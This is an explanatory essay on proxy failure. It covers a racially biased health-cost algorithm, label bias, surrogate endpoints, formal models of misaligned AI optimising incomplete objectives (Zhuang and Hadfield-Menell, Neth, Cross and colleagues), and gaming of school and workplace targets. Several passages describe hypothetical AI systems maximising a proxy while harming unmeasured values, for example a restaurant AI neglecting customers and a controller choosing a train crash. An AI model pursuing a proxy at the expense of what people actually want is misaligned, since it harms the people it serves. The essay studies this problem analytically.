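Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and doctors' appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such product, which predicts each patient's medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. The software does not use race. Cost looks like a reasonable proxy for illness, since sicker patients generally receive more care.

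The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 per cent, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings confirmed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

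The software predicted its target, cost, well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, such as $5,147 and $4,995 a year at the median score. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other likely reasons for the difference, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. Access to care therefore affected cost independently of illness, and a more accurate forecast of cost would have reproduced that effect more closely.

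Unequal access lowers the same group's costs every year, so this error does not cancel out over several years as the luck in a school's exam results does. More data of the same kind would only show the same pattern.

To measure the effect on who got help, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7 per cent to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the software was meant to predict, which a hospital would not know when it chose patients. The 46.5 per cent is therefore better as a measure of the disparity than as a forecast of what new software would achieve.

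In a second experiment, closer to what a hospital could do, researchers trained new algorithms on the same inputs but with different targets, and looked at the top 3 per cent of patients under each.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
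| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, and the selected group had about 40 per cent more of the illness. The version trained on cost was still far better than chance, since the 3 per cent of patients it selected had 10.5 per cent of the chronic conditions. In the terms used here, choosing by cost produced a shortfall. Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure whether the programme improved anyone's health, and they adopted the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most.

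Doctors, who had the final say on most enrolments, did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, close to the 18.3 per cent expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to predict a combination of health and cost instead, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

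All of this concerns using cost for selection. Intervening to lower cost could be worse. If an insurer closed a clinic in a poor district, spending there would fall, at least for a while, and the residents would be sicker. The proxy would have improved because its other cause, access to care, had worsened.

Replacing cost with a medical diagnosis does not fully solve the problem, because a diagnosis also requires access to a doctor. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, stress that health data are imperfect measures of both inputs and outcomes, so algorithms can reproduce existing errors and even magnify them. For example, a hospital database contains a stroke only if the patient sought help and a doctor recognised it. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people have a stroke, whether they visit doctors often or rarely, but doctors record nine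 of those 10 strokes among frequent visitors and only five among infrequent ones. An algorithm trained on these records would rate frequent visitors as almost twice as likely to have a stroke. If the hospital then gave them more brain scans, it would find more of their strokes, and the next version of the algorithm would rate them higher still.

The same caution applies to the count of chronic conditions that Obermeyer and colleagues used, because it also depends on diagnosis. If Black patients' conditions are more likely to go undiagnosed, the true gap in illness is larger than the one they found.

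### When more information makes the prediction worse

Developers often give an algorithm every input they have, expecting it to use whatever improves its predictions and ignore the rest. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that this can fail when the algorithm learns to predict a proxy. Their main example is US courts, where judges use software to estimate whether an arrested person will commit another crime. The software learns from later arrests because nobody has a record of all crimes.

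Where a person lives can then be a harmful input. For example, two districts might have ten people each, five of whom commit an offence every year and five of whom never do. Each year, police might catch four of the five offenders in the heavily policed district but only one of the five in the other. Six people in the heavily policed district would then have had no arrest last year, and one of them would be an offender. In the lightly policed district, nine would have had no arrest, and four of them would be offenders. A clean record is much better evidence of good behaviour where police would probably have caught an offender.

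Next year, though, people with clean records face a 13 per cent chance of arrest in the heavily policed district, compared with 9 per cent in the lightly policed one. An algorithm that uses district as an input will correctly predict a higher arrest rate for the heavily policed group. A judge who reads this as a forecast of crime will be wrong, because 17 per cent of that group will offend, compared with 44 per cent of those in the lightly policed district.

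Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a rule. Compare cases that are alike on every other input. If the extra input is positively correlated with the proxy but negatively correlated with the outcome, or the other way round, leave it out. The rule applies exactly when the prediction changes in a straight line with the extra input. Behind it is a more general formula for the average squared error in predicting the outcome:

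error with the extra input − error without it = V − 2C

V is the additional variation in the proxy that the input explains, which is never negative. C measures how the fuller algorithm's predictions vary with the true outcome among cases alike on the other inputs. If C is zero or negative, an input that changes the predictions makes them worse. The formula implies that an input can also make predictions worse when its links with the proxy and the outcome have the same sign. This happens if C is positive but smaller than half of V, because the algorithm gives the input more weight than its link with the outcome justifies.

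Additional inputs generally help when the proxy differs from the outcome only by independent noise. They can do harm when they affect the proxy other than through the outcome, as more policing can raise arrests even when crime stays the same.

Applying the rule may require information that the data don't contain. An analyst can use arrest records to calculate how an input relates to arrests, but has to assume or separately measure how it relates to unrecorded crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used real data on 25,918 felony arrests from one US county and on rearrests, but had to simulate the offending. Leaving out the district improved the predictions when they assumed that, among people of the same age and arrest record, those from heavily policed areas offended less. Including it was better when they assumed a strong enough relationship in the opposite direction. Whether to include the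 district therefore depends on the assumption, and the study doesn't establish which assumption is true of the county.

Their health-care test is more informative because it has a measure of the outcome. Using a synthetic copy of Obermeyer and colleagues' data, which preserves the main statistical patterns but protects patients' privacy, they trained two algorithms to predict cost. One used 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. They then counted how many of the patients each algorithm chose had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The algorithm with fewer inputs found more of these patients at every programme size, and also enrolled more Black patients. A hospital that can only train an algorithm to predict cost may therefore do better by leaving past costs out of the inputs.

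In the workshop paper *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025) conclude that learning from data with a causal structure, without taking that structure into account, makes the proxy diverge from the true goal. They distinguish three structures in which this happens, including the familiar one with a hidden common cause. Their result concerns learners that ignore the structure, so it leaves open how much a learner would gain from modelling it.

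### Surrogates that work

Doctors use surrogates all the time, and the arrhythmia trial is not a good reason to stop. Surrogates make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper, so patients get effective drugs sooner. Waiting to count deaths delays effective drugs, and some patients die who would have lived with earlier treatment. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients.

Blood pressure, for example, is a well-supported surrogate. Randomised trials have compared death rates between people given drugs to lower their blood pressure and people whose pressure was left higher. Obermeyer and colleagues used a 2016 analysis of this evidence by Ettehad and colleagues to estimate that the 5.7-point difference in systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) between their Black and White patients corresponded to a 7.6 per cent difference in the death rate. At that rate,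 lowering pressure by 10 points would prevent about 13 per cent of deaths.

Obermeyer and colleagues made a similar estimate for blood sugar, where the gap between the two groups implied a 30 per cent difference in deaths, larger than the estimate for blood pressure. That figure came from a study that followed people over time without assigning them to treatments. It is good evidence that high blood sugar predicts death, which was enough to show that one group was sicker. But it is a weaker basis for setting a target, because deciding how far to lower blood sugar with a drug would require trials like those done for blood pressure.

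A single trial that records both the surrogate and deaths shows whether one drug's effects on the two agree. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed using such a trial to test whether the drug's effect on the outcome disappears after allowing for the surrogate. The test would expose the drug that damages the liver, because treated patients die more often than untreated patients with the same surrogate reading. But Shafie Khorassani and colleagues note that a hidden common cause of the surrogate and the outcome can distort the result. Random assignment does not remove this problem, because it balances the groups before treatment and doctors measure the surrogate afterwards.

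VanderWeele concluded, according to Shafie Khorassani and colleagues, that the most effective approach is to study the surrogate over several trials. Each trial is one point on a graph of the effect on the outcome against the effect on the surrogate. If larger improvements in the surrogate consistently go with larger improvements in the outcome, the surrogate is probably useful for predicting the outcome in the next trial. *Five criteria for using a surrogate endpoint to predict treatment effect* (Baker, 2017) also uses data from multiple earlier trials. Trials of drugs that work in different ways are especially valuable, because such drugs are unlikely to have the same side effect.

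A close correlation on this graph is still not a guarantee. Suppose that in earlier trials the effect on the surrogate averaged 1 and the effect on the outcome averaged 0.5, that both had a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation was 0.9. If all the effects are normally distributed and precisely measured, a new drug that improves the surrogate by s has an expected effect on the outcome of

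0.5 + 0.9 × (s − 1)

with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. A drug that improves the surrogate by 0.5 has an expected effect of only 0.05, and a 45 per cent chance of doing harm. To bring that chance down to 2.5 per cent, the drug would have to improve the surrogate by about 1.4. Conversely, Shafie Khorassani and colleagues show that the risk can be small even with a weak correlation, provided that the drugs have large benefits on both measures. A regulator who asks only how strongly the two effects correlate can therefore approve a drug with a small effect on a well-supported surrogate and little reason to expect that it will help.

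These calculations assume that the new drug comes from the same population as the old ones. That is reasonable for a slightly different version of an existing drug. But a drug that lowers blood pressure by a new mechanism may have a side effect that no earlier drug had, and the previous trials contain no information about that side effect, however many trials there were.

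## What happens to the things the objective does not mention?

Nobody can tell from a surrogate alone whether a new drug will have a harmful side effect. Some harm to unmeasured things is easier to predict, because measured and unmeasured things often compete for the same money, time or space. If a school adds an hour of test practice to the week, it has to take the hour from something else.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition in general terms. The paper is about AI systems that pursue an incomplete statement of what people want, but the mathematics applies equally to a ministry or a company.

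### A model with a shared limit

The model describes the state of the world as a list of numbers, called features, which might include happiness, beauty or advertising revenue. It has four parts:

- The true value of a state depends on all the features. Raising any one of them while the others stay fixed raises the value.
- The proxy depends on only some of the features, which makes it a *subset proxy*. Raising any feature that it counts raises the proxy.
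- Every feature uses up a shared resource, and the total cost of a state must stay within a fixed limit.
- Each feature has a lower bound, below which it cannot fall.

Value, proxy and cost are all continuous, so a small enough change in the features changes each only slightly. An optimiser starts from a state whose cost is within the limit and changes the features until the proxy is as high as the limit allows.

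Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its value is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these features can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because well-being in particular is very hard to measure.

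Suppose no feature can fall below zero, and the site starts with 2 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The squares add up to 80, below the limit of 100, so revenue and engagement can rise for a while without reducing the other two. If the site then cuts diversity and well-being equally to make more room, the total peaks at 20, when all four features equal 5. But the proxy can keep rising until revenue and engagement are each 7.07 and the other two are zero, and by then the total has fallen to 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, value also rose, levelled off and fell. They tried every pair of features as the proxy, and each pair eventually left the site worse off than at the start.

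### Why every ignored feature ends at its minimum

Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound there. For example, if the proxy includes happiness but not beauty, beauty is at its lower bound in that final state. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Assume that the proxy has reached its maximum while beauty is still above its lower bound.
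2. Reduce beauty very slightly. The proxy stays the same, because it does not count beauty, but the cost falls, because every feature costs something.
3. Spend the saving on a little more happiness. Cost is continuous, so some small increase will fit within the limit.
4. The proxy is now higher than its supposed maximum, which is impossible. Beauty must therefore have been at its lower bound already.

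This proof does not use true value. An ignored feature goes to its minimum however much or little it matters, so the theorem alone cannot establish that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this state could even be optimal.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a case where the best available state has none of the feature the proxy omits. Two features, x and y, cannot be negative or add up to more than 5. The true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. Maximising y leads to x = 0 and y = 5, which has a true value of 10. No other possible state is as good, because a unit of y adds twice as much value as a unit of x.

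### Happiness and beauty

In Neth's main example, value is happiness plus beauty, or x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and the limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

so each extra unit of happiness or beauty costs twice as much as the one before. The best affordable state has equal amounts of each, about 3.32, and is worth about 6.64. The proxy is happiness alone. The table gives the most happiness that the limit allows at several levels of beauty.

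| Beauty | Most happiness possible | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Cutting beauty from 3 to 2 raises happiness by 0.42, but cutting it from 1 to 0 raises happiness by only 0.08. An optimiser that maximises only happiness makes both cuts, since each raises the proxy, and ends at the bottom of the table, where beauty is 0.

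Whether this is harm depends on the starting point, as in the similar example by a reader of *Constructing Goodhart*. A society that starts with 3 of each is harmed, because its value falls from 6 to 4.25. One that starts with 2 of each has a value of 4 and ends slightly better off, but there is still a shortfall because it could have had 6.64.

### The compactness condition

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem concerns when the final state is bad, and it relies on compactness. A set of states is compact if it is finite in extent and includes its boundary. Their condition is that, ignoring the lower bounds, for any level of value, the feasible states worth at least that much form a compact set. Loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable.

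If the condition holds, maximising any subset proxy can push value below any given level, provided an ignored feature has a low enough lower bound. If the condition fails, there is at least one subset proxy for which maximisation need not have this effect.

The happiness example meets the condition. Reducing the lower bound for beauty from 0 to −1 would make the final value about 3.29, and reducing it to −10 would make it about −5.68. Happiness would increase negligibly in both cases, because almost the whole budget is already spent on it.

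Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the value gained by spending slightly more of the resource on it. The condition holds if, as each feature grows, its sensitivity never rises and eventually approaches zero. There are also two technical requirements: value and cost must each be a sum of separate contributions from the features, and the cost of an extra unit of any feature must never fall below some positive amount.

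The first of Neth's two objections is that the lower bound may not be low enough for the theorem to apply. The society that starts with 2 of each meets the compactness condition, yet it gains from pursuing happiness alone, because beauty cannot fall below zero. Compactness alone therefore gives no reason to expect harm in a particular case. This doesn't refute the theorem, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list a sufficiently low bound among their criteria.

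The second objection is that the condition excludes any measure of value with a lower limit. Suppose value is 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1. This ranks states exactly as x + y does, so moving from 3 of each to happiness alone is still a loss. But every feasible state now has a value above zero, and without the lower bounds the set of feasible states is unbounded, so the condition fails. Neth finds it implausible that proxies could do harm only where there is no limit to how bad things can get. This objection rules out compactness as the general explanation.

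### Two conditions that fit the cases better

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest possible value has at least one ignored feature above its lower bound. Under this condition, maximising the proxy always leads to a worse state than pursuing the outcome directly, because it pushes every ignored feature to its lower bound.

*Actual Balance* compares the final state with the starting point. It holds if some ignored feature starts above its lower bound and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the start. When it holds, maximising the proxy ends in harm. In the happiness example, Minimal Balance holds for both societies. No state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for the society that starts at 6 but not for the one that starts at 4.

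The new conditions also require weaker assumptions about value. Compactness requires differences in value to have meaningful sizes, as differences in temperature do. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best. Someone who doubts that anyone can put a number on human welfare can still accept either new condition.

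To argue for Minimal Balance, Neth imagines each feature as a person bargaining over a fixed budget. A reasonable settlement would not leave all the people whose features are missing from the proxy with nothing. The argument for Actual Balance is that the world is already somewhat well-rounded. A university department might improve by publishing more papers, even if each were slightly less important. But if it stopped caring about importance altogether, no number of papers would make up for the loss.

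The argument for harm depends mainly on Actual Balance. By the first theorem, every ignored feature ends up at its lower bound, and Actual Balance then implies almost immediately that the result is worse than the start. Somebody still has to judge whether the condition holds, which means judging the importance of things nobody measures. Neth concludes that procedures such as cost-benefit analysis are often self-defeating in the long run, but this follows only where Actual Balance holds and people keep maximising the same fixed metric.

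Harm can also occur when Actual Balance fails. The recommendation website's total fell from 16 to 14.1, but the condition fails there because a site with no diversity, or one with no well-being, could still reach a total of 17.3 by sharing its resources equally among the other three features. The harm came from losing both at once. Harm would follow if every feasible state with all the ignored features at their lower bounds were worse than the start.

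Neth also defines two measures of loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is the value of the best feasible state minus the value of the state that maximises the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is the value of the starting state minus the value of the state that maximises the proxy.

In the happiness example, the ideal loss is about 2.40 from either starting point. The actual loss is 1.75 (a harm) for the society that starts with 3 of each and −0.25 (a gain) for the one that starts with 2.

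Ideal loss also limits how much value is worth giving up for better measurement. Finding out how to maximise the true value is worthwhile if it sacrifices less than 2.40 of that value, at least when the only alternative is to push the proxy to its maximum. There is often a better alternative: stopping when happiness reached 4 and beauty was still 2 would lose only 0.64 compared with the best state. Both papers discuss stopping early or changing the proxy along the way.

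### Counting everything but weighing it wrongly

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that adding the missing features to the proxy may not be enough. They study "tradeoff proxies", which rise with every feature people care about but may trade one feature for another at the wrong rate. In their example, a restaurant's AI system has an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It can still end up buying the cheapest ingredients and serving as many meals as possible to customers who are not satisfied at all.

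Their theorem applies when the features are bounded. In that case, some tradeoff proxy is certain to push value down to a given level or below, under enough optimisation pressure, if and only if some state on the Pareto frontier (the set of all Pareto optimal states) is worth no more than that level.

In the happiness example, the worst states on the frontier are the two corners, where either beauty or happiness is zero, and both are worth 4.25. Maximising 19 times happiness plus beauty does as badly as maximising happiness alone, even though it counts both features. But maximising any proxy that rises with both features leads to a state worth at least 4.25.

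Moderate errors in the weights do much less damage here. Maximising a proxy that gives happiness twice the weight of beauty gives a value of 6.47, compared with the best possible 6.64. With four times the weight, the value is 6, so a society that started with 3 of each would be no better or worse off, and only larger errors would do harm. On other frontiers the same errors could do more damage, and the theorem also allows proxies more complicated than a weighted sum.

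Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that are accurate for nearly every state. For example, two railway switches have four possible combined settings, one of which makes two trains crash. A controller that assigns the right value to the other three settings but ranks the crash highest will choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for worlds that vary continuously. For any test of average agreement with human values, however strict, some proxy passes and still leads to the worst possible state, because it assigns a falsely high value to a small region around that state.

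These results concern which proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say they have not shown that such proxies are likely, and that the spiked proxy in their proof is not particularly natural. Estimating the danger would require knowing how often a training method produces each kind of proxy, and their model does not include those frequencies.

### If the assumptions fail

The first theorem requires every ignored feature to count toward the limit. If the limit applied only to happiness, step 2 of the proof would fail, because reducing beauty would not make room for more happiness. A society that started with 3 of each could raise happiness to 4.32 and keep all its beauty, for a value of 7.32. Beauty could still fall by accident, because the proxy would give no reason to protect it.

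Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a related case, in which the ignored features use resources but the optimiser must leave them unchanged. If the proxy also values the measured features correctly, given the levels of the ignored ones, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. The same society would stop at 3.58 of happiness and 3 of beauty, where true value is only 0.06 below the best possible. This approach is difficult because it requires holding constant many features that nobody has listed.

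**Ignored features may rise along with measured ones.** The proof assumes that an optimiser can reduce beauty without reducing happiness. Suppose instead that every unit of happiness unavoidably brings half a unit of beauty. The highest achievable happiness is then 4, with 2 of beauty, and each increase in happiness up to that point also raises value.

A past correlation between happiness and beauty does not ensure that maximising one will preserve the other, because they may only share a cause, such as wealth. Neth considers the extreme case where value depends only on x and the proxy depends only on y, chosen because x and y had tended to rise together. If x and y draw on the same resource and can vary separately, maximising y drives x to its minimum, however closely they were once correlated.

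Lower bounds matter as much as costs. If something prevented beauty from falling below 2, the society that started with 3 of happiness and 3 of beauty would end with 4 of happiness and 2 of beauty, leaving it as well off as before. With a lower bound of 2.5, its total would rise from 6 to about 6.34. Maximising a proxy that omits something important can therefore be harmless if other forces keep that thing from falling far. Laws and habits often do this, though sustained pressure to raise the proxy may weaken them.

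The model also keeps the limit fixed, but pursuing a proxy such as profit may lead to inventions that make everything cheaper, which in effect raises the limit. In the happiness example, happiness without any beauty would have to reach 6 to match the value of starting with 3 of each. The limit would have to rise from 20 to 65 to allow that.

The theorems describe only where optimisation ends, so they do not show how fast any of this happens. If happiness and beauty both start at 3, a frugal optimiser would first use up the spare resources and then give up beauty only as needed. Value would stay at 6 or above until happiness reached 4. By then the proxy would have made 80 per cent of its possible gain, so all the harm would come in the last fifth. A wasteful optimiser might instead begin by raising happiness to 3.1 and cutting beauty to zero, which would also raise the proxy but cut value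 almost in half in one step.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same kind of waste to show that, in the worst case, the only safe choice is to switch the optimiser off immediately. They get better guarantees by assuming that the optimiser gives up features the proxy ignores only when doing so increases the proxy. Real optimisers may also run out of time or money long before they reach the final state, and Neth acknowledges that the results cover only the long run.

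### Is the failure inherent?

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) make the much broader claim that proxy failure is an inherent risk in any system that pursues a goal, whether a government, market, brain or evolving species. In their terms, a regulator with a goal rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. The agents need not be people, or even conscious.

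In Hanoi in 1902, French officials who feared the plague paid for dead rats and later for rats' tails. People delivered thousands of tails. Rats without tails began to appear in the city, perhaps because catchers had left them alive to breed, and some people farmed rats for the money. When the payments stopped, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

According to John and colleagues, a proxy comes under pressure to fail when rewards or selection depend on it and the system is complex enough to contain ways of raising it that do not serve the goal equally well. Agents then shift towards whatever raises the proxy most efficiently, potentially neglecting things that serve only the goal. This is close to the competition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, although farming rats harmed the goal directly instead of only diverting resources from it.

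John and colleagues accept that the pressure does not always make a proxy fail. A proxy may be so directly tied to the goal that nobody can fake it, as with some signals between animals. A company whose internal targets stray too far from profit can lose out to competitors. And a proxy can inflate without becoming useless, as when all grades rise but better pupils still get higher ones. These exceptions make the claim more plausible but harder to test, because if a proxy keeps working, one can always say that something held the pressure back. They acknowledge that the idea that greater complexity makes failure more likely is a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing.

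In a commentary published with the article, the psychologist Bruce Burns compares proxies with mental shortcuts, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. These shortcuts lead to mistakes but don't seem to get worse with use. Burns suggests that this is because no one involved has a conflicting aim. He thinks rats' tails might have worked reasonably well as a proxy if the people of Hanoi had cared as much about reducing the number of rats as the officials did. Conflicting aims explain Hanoi well, but they can't explain every case. The doctors in the arrhythmia trial wanted their patients to live, and the optimiser in the happiness example has no aims apart from the proxy.

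A more serious objection is that failure depends on whose goal one considers. John and colleagues count the peacock's tail as a possible failure, because peahens may choose showy mates over healthy ones. The biologist Peter Nonacs replies that having many grandchildren is what matters in evolution. A son with a bright tail attracts more mates, so on this view the tail is an accurate guide. Tuomas Pernu makes the point more generally, arguing that drug addiction is a failure for the person but a success for the brain's dopamine system, which is working as it should.

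This objection is weak where somebody clearly wants a particular outcome, as the officials in Hanoi did. It is much stronger in biology, where an observer chooses the goal and can often turn a failure into a success by choosing a different one. That weakens the case for treating peacocks and performance targets as examples of one law.

José-Miguel Fernández-Dols blames the goals themselves. He argues that aims such as liberty or justice are too abstract for any measure to capture, and that institutions can survive for centuries with measures that plainly fail to do so. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell avoid this difficulty in their model by assuming that a true value exists, even if nobody can write it down.

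Jakob Kapeller and colleagues accept the mechanism but argue that many proxies are bad for other reasons. Academic publishers earn profit margins of 20 to 40 per cent, partly because researchers write and review papers for them without payment, so profit is a poor sign of how well these companies serve science. Universities that count public influence as a benefit to society would have rated the eugenicists of the 1920s highly, because they had huge audiences. Both proxies were misleading from the start, so checking whether they have become less accurate since people began to pursue them would not reveal the problem.

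## What do management targets miss?

The management scholar Steven Kerr argued in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1975) that organisations often reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but promote lecturers mainly for their research.

One of Kerr's cases was an insurance company that wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately. It judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complain when they receive too little, but seldom when they receive too much. The company also tracked how many claims its clerks paid within two days, and writing to a surgeon to clear up a doubtful claim took longer than that. New clerks soon learned to pay when in doubt.

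Kerr put much of the blame on managers' preference for simple, countable standards and their habit of rewarding the most visible work. His evidence is mostly examples like this one, so it shows that the mismatch occurs, but not how often or how much harm it does.

Later research has identified three ways a target can fail to achieve its purpose. Staff may shift effort from unmeasured work to measured work. They may game the target, for instance by falsifying records. Managers may also come to treat the measure as the goal itself, which accounting researchers call *surrogation*. The same target can cause all three, but the kind of evidence differs for each.

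### Ten hours and two tasks

Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between drilling the basic skills in a test and encouraging curiosity and good writing, which the test does not cover. Each task has diminishing returns, and the outcome is

√(measured hours) + √(unmeasured hours)

| Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Measured result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
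| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Splitting the hours evenly between the measured and unmeasured tasks gives the best outcome, 4.47. If the teacher began with an even split, a bonus that draws every hour to the measured task raises the measured result by 41 per cent but cuts the outcome by 29 per cent, to 3.16. Moving the first hour barely lowers the outcome, while moving the last one accounts for nearly two thirds of the loss.

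A bonus may also lead people to work longer. If a teacher would otherwise have worked only four hours, evenly split, the outcome would have been 2.83. Ten hours of pure drilling improves on that, though it still produces less than ten evenly split hours would. Five evenly split hours would produce the same outcome as ten hours of drilling, so in this example a bonus that draws all effort to the measured task has to more than double total hours before the outcome improves.

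Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used a model of this kind to explain why so many employees earn fixed wages. Earlier theory covered only one task at a time. In that theory, the only drawback of a bonus was that it tied workers' pay to measured results, which depend partly on luck. This drawback could not explain why employers used bonuses so little.

In the two-task version, the employer pays a fixed sum plus α times the measured result, so α is the strength of the bonus. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each task by weighing the expected pay against the personal cost of the effort. The employer knows this and chooses the α that gives the two of them the largest combined benefit. If the worker does some of both tasks, the best bonus is, in simplified notation,

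α = (B₁ − D × B₂) / (1 + r × σ² × K)

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively, is worth to the employer. D is how much unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. In the denominator, r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance in the measure due to luck, and K is how much the bonus must rise to get one more unit of measured effort.

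Suppose B₁ and B₂ both equal 1 and luck does not affect the measure, so the denominator is 1. If the tasks do not compete, D is 0 and the best bonus is 1, the full value of the work. If each extra unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort, the best bonus is 0.5. If it displaces a whole unit, the best bonus is 0, even though the measure is perfectly accurate. Making a test of basic skills more accurate would not solve this problem, because the test would still leave out other work.

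The two tasks can also help each other. If drilling made writing easier to teach, so that each extra unit of effort on drilling added half a unit of unmeasured effort on writing, the best bonus would be 1.5.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder takes care. They assume that the job is worth nothing without care, that the builder has no preference between the two tasks, and that the builder will happily work some hours without a bonus and divide them as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then leads the builder to spend no time on care, while a penalty for punctuality would lead the builder to spend all of it on care. A fixed wage is therefore best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

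Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on ignored features predicts the same extreme, but here it depends on the builder caring only about pay and total hours. A builder who takes pride in careful work will give up only some of that care for a small bonus. The assumption that people do useful work without a bonus matters just as much, because otherwise a fixed wage would produce no work.

Incentives at Burger King and McDonald's fit the model. The chains owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. On Holmstrom and Milgrom's account, franchisees can safely have strong sales incentives because they also own the long-term value of the business and lose money if they neglect it. A salaried manager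 with the same incentives could let the restaurant deteriorate without bearing that loss.

Such patterns could have other explanations. For example, home-building contracts rarely include bonuses for finishing on time, but Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that this may be because homeowners keep changing the design. Measuring what happened to the unrewarded work after someone introduced a target gives firmer evidence.

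Under the model, a school could also divide the work differently. If one teacher drilled basic skills and another taught writing, the school could pay the first by results without giving the second a reason to neglect writing.

### When pupils take a second test

In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a new state test, gave cash rewards to schools whose scores improved enough, and threatened sanctions against those whose scores fell. A sample of Kentucky pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that carried no rewards for schools. In *The Validity of Gains on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Koretz and Barron (1998) compared the changes in scores on the two tests, measured in standard deviations.

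| Subject and period | Rewarded state test | Federal test |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, age about 10, 1992–94 | +0.76 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics, age about 10, 1992–96 | +0.61 | +0.17 |
| Mathematics, age about 14, 1992–96 | +0.52 | +0.13 |

Reading scores on the federal test did not improve, although they should have if pupils had become much better at reading. Mathematics scores improved, but only by about a quarter as much as on the state test. If pupils don't try hard on the federal test because it doesn't count, their scores would be lower every year, but the improvement need not be smaller. The mathematics results clearly show a shortfall, but neither subject's results are good evidence of harm, since the fall in reading scores is tiny.

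*Accountability, incentives and behavior* (Jacob, 2005) used the same kind of comparison in Chicago and also examined how schools responded. From 1996–97, the city put low-scoring schools on probation and made low-scoring pupils in certain grades repeat the year. Scores on the city's test then rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with other large Midwestern cities, but younger pupils did no better than before on a state test with lower stakes.

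Jacob found that teachers had shifted their attention away from science and social studies, which did not count. This is direct evidence that effort moved to measured work. Schools also placed more pupils in special education and held some back before the years in which scores counted. These decisions are harder to classify, because a teacher may sincerely believe that a struggling pupil needs another year, while the pupil's absence from the results also helps the school.

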